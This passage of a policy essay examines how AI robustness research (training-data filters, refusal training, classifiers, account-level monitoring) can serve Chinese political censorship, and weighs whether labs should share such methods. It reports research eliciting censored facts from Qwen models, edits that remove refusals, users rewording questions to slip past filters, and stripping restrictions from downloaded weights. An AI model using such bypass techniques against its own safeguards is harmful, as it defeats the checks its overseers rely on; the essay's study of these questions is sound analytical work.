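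The gap that O'Brien and colleagues found also matters less to a censor. An attacker who wants weapons can look for papers and give them to the model, but someone who has never heard of Tiananmen has no account of it to provide, and a search tool limited to the censored Chinese internet will not supply one. Someone who already has a foreign account does not need the chatbot to learn about the event.

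### The Chinese duty to filter

China already requires companies to filter training data. Under a standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in 2025, a company must sample each data source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use the source. A source can be a whole web domain, so this rule can exclude an entire foreign news site, including its sports coverage. The company must then filter all its remaining training data with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or similar means.

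The term "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 of the 31 risks, including subversion and harm to the national image. To check the result, evaluators inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of these must be acceptable. They also inspect at least 10% of the data with software, and 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

A company could meet these pass marks and still produce a model that can describe a particular event. Suppose it has a billion documents, and 10,000 of them, or 0.001%, describe the Tiananmen killings. The company could keep them all and still pass both checks, because the software check alone allows 2% forbidden material, or about 20 million documents. Removing a subject completely, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, requires searching for that subject, and the standard tests only the overall share of forbidden material.

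### Whether Qwen has forgotten Tiananmen

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2 October 2026), which draws on Hirundo's research, reports that Qwen often refuses to respond. A model can refuse to discuss something it could describe, so the refusals don't establish the claim in the article's summary line that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". If that claim were literally true, filtering might have worked better than the standard requires.

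The experiments by Casademunt and colleagues give the best evidence that Qwen's developers left the censored information in the model. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong and listed more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Over ten attempts per question, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters gave 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The training didn't supply the additional facts, so they must already have been in the model.

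Qwen3 models could also classify their own answers about these subjects as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model. This would be hard to explain if the developers had filtered the relevant history out of the training data.

The result does not show that Qwen3 has kept everything. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so they may have missed subjects on which it has no information. The remaining 27% of the facts might be hidden, absent or simply unmentioned.

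Frank's results are more mixed. He edited four small models to remove a signal associated with political sensitivity and reports that three of them then answered accurately. But in the sample from those three, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and partly accurate ones from five to seven. One of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had often answered accurately before the edit.

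The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but named the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Only about 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the censorship, and that his edit therefore removed both. The edit may also have damaged the model more generally, since 19% of the answers were incoherent.

Comparing answers in English and Chinese gives clearer evidence for another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1. It gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive prompts in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. The model could provide the information, but whether it did depended on the language of the question.

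Individual conversations provide similar evidence. According to Rediff's *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'*, Qwen mentioned a military deployment at Tiananmen, then retracted the statement when pressed by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's laws on state threats. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose reasoning included instructions to stay positive about China and avoid criticism. Neither example proves much alone, because models can make things up and misdescribe how they reach an answer.

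The Qwen3 models that researchers have examined closely mostly withhold what they have learned about Tiananmen. Filtered training data may still explain some gaps. Pan and Xu caution that differences in training data could account for part of the contrast between Chinese and foreign models, according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*. But if the information is still in the weights, Chinese developers' present methods have not removed it, and research on removing knowledge would offer them a way to do so.

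### Control by the service

A company that runs a chatbot can filter its inputs and outputs even if somebody else built the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that these filters, unlike safety training and training-data filtering, do not require large amounts of computing and data or access to the training process.

Alibaba may already use a filter outside the model. According to the anoni.net report, the research project SpeechMap got unusually many errors when it sent political questions to the commercial Qwen-Max, and took them as a sign of such a filter. Frank also got so many errors from several Qwen services that the results were unusable. Errors can have technical causes, so this is only indirect evidence.

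Under section 6.5 of China's standard, providers must announce that they will take measures such as suspension when a user enters illegal or unhealthy information many times in a row or a certain number of times in one day. Providers set these thresholds themselves.

These controls can work even if the model has no restrictions at all. Suppose a filter detects a share d of forbidden messages, the model answers every message that gets through, and the provider closes an account after m detections. If attempts are independent, a persistent user obtains at least one forbidden answer before losing the account with probability

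1 − d^m

| Share of forbidden messages detected | Account closed after 3 detections | Account closed after 5 detections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 41% |
| 95% | 14% | 23% |
| 99% | 3% | 5% |

With a 99% detection rate and a limit of three, only 3% of persistent users would ever get an answer, even from a completely unrestricted model. The provider needs a good filter instead of a robust model. Research on robust classifiers still helps the provider, because the detection rate falls if users learn to word their questions so that the filter misses them. Research on making the model itself refuse helps much less.

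Requiring several detections also protects most innocent users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and someone sends 20 a day, the chance of three or more false alarms in a day is about 0.1%. The risk is much higher for a student who spends the day asking permitted questions about modern Chinese history.

Suspending an account works only if the user cannot easily open another. Identity checks would prevent users from doing so, and would also let the authorities find out who asked a given question. Section 6 of the standard does not require identity checks for adults, but it requires providers to keep minors out of services that are unsuitable for them. Providers may check identity for other reasons, and even asking for a phone number makes a second account harder to get.

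The standard extends some of these controls to models that run on a user's own device. Users have to activate the service through official channels. The product must check the model's output with keywords or similar technology. It must also keep safety logs that it can upload when the device is online or that someone can export. The provider must update the keyword list regularly over the internet. A phone with a weak model could therefore still block a forbidden answer and keep a record of the attempt.

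Someone who downloads the same model's weights from a public website gets neither the keyword filter nor the log. The anoni.net report found no provision in China's 2023 Measures specifically about publishing weights. So a Chinese company can run a closely monitored chatbot in China while people elsewhere download its model and remove the restrictions.

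## Publishing and sharing robustness research with states that censor

Researchers outside China decide whether to publish methods that make refusals and filters harder to bypass, and whether to develop such methods with Chinese companies and universities, though they have no say in what the Chinese government censors. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

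### The case for sharing

A weakly guarded model can do harm far from the country that built it. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that even competitors therefore gain by pooling some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. The document came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and updates *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

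This argument supports sharing methods for keeping weapons material out of training data more than it supports sharing better classifiers. A better classifier would protect a company's own service but not downloaded copies of its model, and a determined attacker would use one of those copies. Classifiers work on services inside the country, which are what a censor mainly wants to control. Keeping weapons material out of training data does more to protect the rest of the world because it also affects the downloaded copies.

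Withholding research may also achieve little. Anthropic has described how it trains its classifiers, OpenAI has released models that enforce whatever policy the operator writes, and Alibaba's classifier already has a political category. Censors also have simpler tools, such as blocking foreign services, closing accounts and training a chatbot to repeat the official position.

These facts reduce the harm from sharing a method, but they can reduce the benefit as well. Suppose a foreign lab is deciding whether to give a Chinese company a better way to train classifiers. The net effect is roughly

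(1 − u) a S − (1 − v) b C

where S is the value of a more robust weapons filter and C is the harm from a more robust political one. The company would build an equally good weapons filter without help with probability u, and an equally good political filter with probability v. If it would not, a and b are the chances that it uses the shared method for weapons and for politics.

If u and v are equal, a method being largely public shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it does not change which is larger. In practice, u and v probably differ. Chinese law gives the company a strong reason to build a political filter on its own, so v may be higher than u, which favours sharing. But the law gives it much less reason to use the method in a weapons filter, so a may be lower than b. With invented values of 50% for u, 90% for v, 20% for a and 100% for b, the expression becomes 0.1S − 0.1C, and the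 decision depends only on whether the weapons filter would do more good than the political filter would do harm.

A low value of a seriously weakens the case for sharing. China's standard does not name weapons among the risks it tests. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. If DeepSeek's weapons safeguards are weak because the company has little reason to strengthen them, one more method will not change much.

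More accurate classifiers could help some Chinese users by letting companies safely answer some of the permitted questions their chatbots now refuse. Liu and colleagues expected Chinese models to refuse even criticism that poses little risk of protest, because companies that fear punishment for allowing too much tend to block more than they have to. More accurate classifiers would also catch more of the forbidden questions that now get through.

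### The case against sharing

The main reason for caution is Ball and Hackemann's argument that whoever improves a safeguard also improves a tool for controlling information. They describe opponents of alignment research who draw the most drastic conclusion, that it should stop altogether. Stopping would leave chatbots' refusals to help with weapons weak everywhere. It would also preserve a way around censorship, but most users would never try it if Roberts is right that friction deters them.

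Another objection to joint work is that it can make censorship look like a safety measure. For example, Huawei's overall score for DeepSeek-R1-Safe covered political content along with other risks. If a foreign university had co-authored that result, it would have lent its name to the political restrictions too.

Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work with no net safety benefit. Their warning concerns research on overseeing very capable AI, which developers could use to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. A political filter presented as a safety feature would fit their definition just as well.

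Governments tend to object to sharing for reasons other than censorship. President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That objection would apply equally to a rival that did not censor, so it is little help in judging which methods help censors.

### Separating methods from policies

A lab can also share some research and withhold the rest. Bucknall and colleagues take this approach, assessing cooperation one research area at a time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sharing filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse material from training data, reasoning that "no developer benefits from this content in their corpus".

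A censor can already write a policy but lacks a reliable way to enforce it. Treating methods as neutral and sharing them freely, while leaving each country to write its own policies, would give a censor what it lacks. A filter that recognises only bioweapon protocols is much less useful to a censor than the technique that produced it. A lab that wants to help block weapons information but not political speech should therefore share material specific to weapons more freely than general methods.

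However, national security concerns may make a government least willing to share the material that is least useful to a censor. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests of what a model knows about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can reveal sensitive information. They describe a case from the early 1960s in which this conflict did not arise. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets and, unlike a classifier, were of no use for controlling what Soviet citizens could read.

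### Where cooperation plans address censorship

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose sensitive information.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

These risks do not include a partner using the results against its own citizens. According to the same source, existing guidance does ask academics to consider a collaborator's political environment and whether others could misuse the research, so a university could raise censorship in an ordinary review of a joint project.

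According to the paper, cooperation is easier on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The possible uses for censorship in the last column of the table are inferences and do not come from the paper.

| Area | Example | Cooperation judged | Possible use for censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI | Watermarks in generated content | Easier | Tracing a protest leaflet to the chatbot that wrote it |
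| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Easier | Counting a forbidden political answer as an incident |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | Harder | Running the same tests with political questions |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content | Harder | Scoring departures from the official account as false |

Both of the easier areas are useful for censorship, so areas that pose less national-security risk are not necessarily less useful to a censor. Protocols may be especially useful because they can give political restrictions international approval. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states use standards bodies to advance their own interests, but regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

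They give tests for false or biased content as an example of work that need not reveal sensitive information. This makes sense if the worry is military secrets. But China's rules prohibit "fake and harmful information", and Alibaba's classifier defines its political category in terms of false claims about governments and history. To build such a test together, Chinese and American researchers would have to agree on which claims are false, including claims about what happened in Beijing in 1989.

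The main report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus does not discuss censorship, perhaps because Bengio and colleagues limit it to technical research and exclude policy research. But their definition of robustness requires only that a system keep behaving as intended, so a chatbot built never to discuss Tiananmen would count as robust if it kept refusing however cleverly users asked.

They also recommend studying whether the written descriptions of how a model should behave respect "relevant legal frameworks", but do not explain what a researcher should do when the law requires censorship. For some contributors this is a practical question, because Alibaba, Huawei, Tsinghua University and Zhejiang University all had people at the Singapore meeting and helped draft China's standard, directly or through a cloud business.

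The two governments have also begun to talk. They agreed to do so during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements from September. Each side promises an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions censorship.

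How the incident channel affects censorship would depend on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A chatbot that describes the Tiananmen killings would not meet that threshold, but it might meet one based on harm to social stability, which is already a category in Chinese law.

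Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Their current tests apply conflicting political standards. China's refusal test rewards a model for declining to discuss separatism, while the American agency CAISI treats agreement with the Communist Party's talking points as a defect. Officials could avoid the conflict by discussing only weapons and cyberattacks.

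It may be hard for outsiders to find out whether they do. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their November meeting that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. If officials reach a similar unwritten understanding about testing, researchers will have no text to show them how it treats political refusals.

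### One classifier method, five ways to share it

Suppose an American lab develops a better way to train classifiers to recognise disguised requests. The method starts from a written policy, as Anthropic's does. An automated attacker then finds disguises that the classifier misses, and the lab adds them to the training data. The lab has used the method only to detect requests about weapons. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot would like to use it too.

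The lab could publish the method but not the data. This would keep dangerous chemistry and working jailbreaks out of the paper, but it would hardly hinder a censor, who needs political examples. The Chinese company could write a list of forbidden political content and generate its own examples. It would lack the lab's collection of disguises, some of which would also work on political questions, but it could use the automated attacker to find new ones. The missing data might matter more to a small developer trying to block weapons requests, since examples of dangerous chemistry are risky to produce. Withholding the data could therefore hinder safety work more than censorship.

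If the lab instead kept the method secret and shared only a finished weapons classifier, the censor would get much less. General safety classifiers from Meta and Nvidia missed most of the political prompts in Alibaba's test, and a classifier trained only on weapons would presumably do no better. The company could still retrain it on political examples if it had the weights. How much this would help depends on whether the classifier's ability to recognise disguised weapons requests carries over to disguised political ones. Attackers who got the weights could also practise against the classifier unnoticed.

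Running the classifier on the lab's own servers would prevent retraining, but it would send Chinese users' messages to an American company, which neither government is likely to welcome. Bengio and colleagues describe confidential computing, in which hardware hides what it is running from the company that operates it. This might let the lab run its classifier in a Chinese data centre without revealing the weights, though they note that the hardware still needs engineering work. None of these arrangements would stop the chatbot's operator from adding its own political filter or advertising that an American lab helps keep the chatbot safe.

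Sharing evaluations instead of defences could also help a censor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on testing systems that monitor and control AI without the same risks as testing the models directly. But a robustness evaluation contains a set of attacks, which adversarial training uses as training data. If the lab shared its automated attacker, which is a large part of the method, the company could replace the weapons requests with political ones, find the disguises that get through and train its filter to block them.

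The lab could avoid this by running the tests itself and reporting only a score for weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer does not know which tests were run. The lab would also have to limit how often the company can take the test, because a company that can try many versions of its filter can use the scores to improve it without seeing the questions. A censoring state could do little with an occasional weapons score except publicize it. The weapons filter would not improve either, unless the company or its customers cared about the score.

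The lab could also attach conditions, such as requiring the company to publish its content policy and let outsiders audit its refusals. Liu and colleagues explain that audits matter because researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. An auditor could repeat their comparison of refusal rates for requests about China and requests about foreign democracies. With 50 requests of each kind, the auditor could measure a gap as large as theirs to within about 15 percentage points. Detecting evasive or false answers would take longer, because someone would have to check their content.

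A published policy would reveal less than an audit. China has already published its list of 31 risks, and a company could meet the requirement to publish a policy by repeating that list. The details are in the company's keyword library and test questions. An audit that covered those would reveal much more, but the state could forbid the company to disclose them.

Technical checks cannot close this gap completely. Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods for verifying whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. With such a method, the company might prove that its weapons classifier was trained only on weapons examples, but not that it had no second classifier for politics. To rule out a second classifier, an auditor would have to verify everything that handles a user's message, including systems the company had not declared.

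An audit can even help the censor. If the auditors publish the political questions that the chatbot answered, the regulator learns where the filter is weak, and Chinese law requires the company to fix it. Auditors could instead publish only the questions that the chatbot refused. If the company breaks its promises, the lab can stop sending updates but cannot take back a method the company has already learned.

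Finally, the lab could insist on protection for researchers who test political restrictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring users for misuse can hinder useful testing. The company could promise not to sue testers or close their accounts. But if it knows which accounts belong to testers, it can give them franker answers than it gives everyone else. It also cannot promise that the police will leave a tester in China alone. Researchers abroad can safely test downloaded weights without anyone's permission, though this does not test the filters around the Chinese service.

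Protected researchers would still have to decide whom to tell about the flaws they find. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells the developer first, so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. If the flaw lets users bypass a political restriction, telling the developer would help the censor. Publishing a working jailbreak would also alert the censor, and might help people get weapons advice from the same model. Researchers could publish only the general type of attack and its success rate, which would show the public how well the restrictions hold while giving the company less help in fixing the flaw. Even then, a low success rate would reassure the regulator, and a high one could lead it to demand a better filter.
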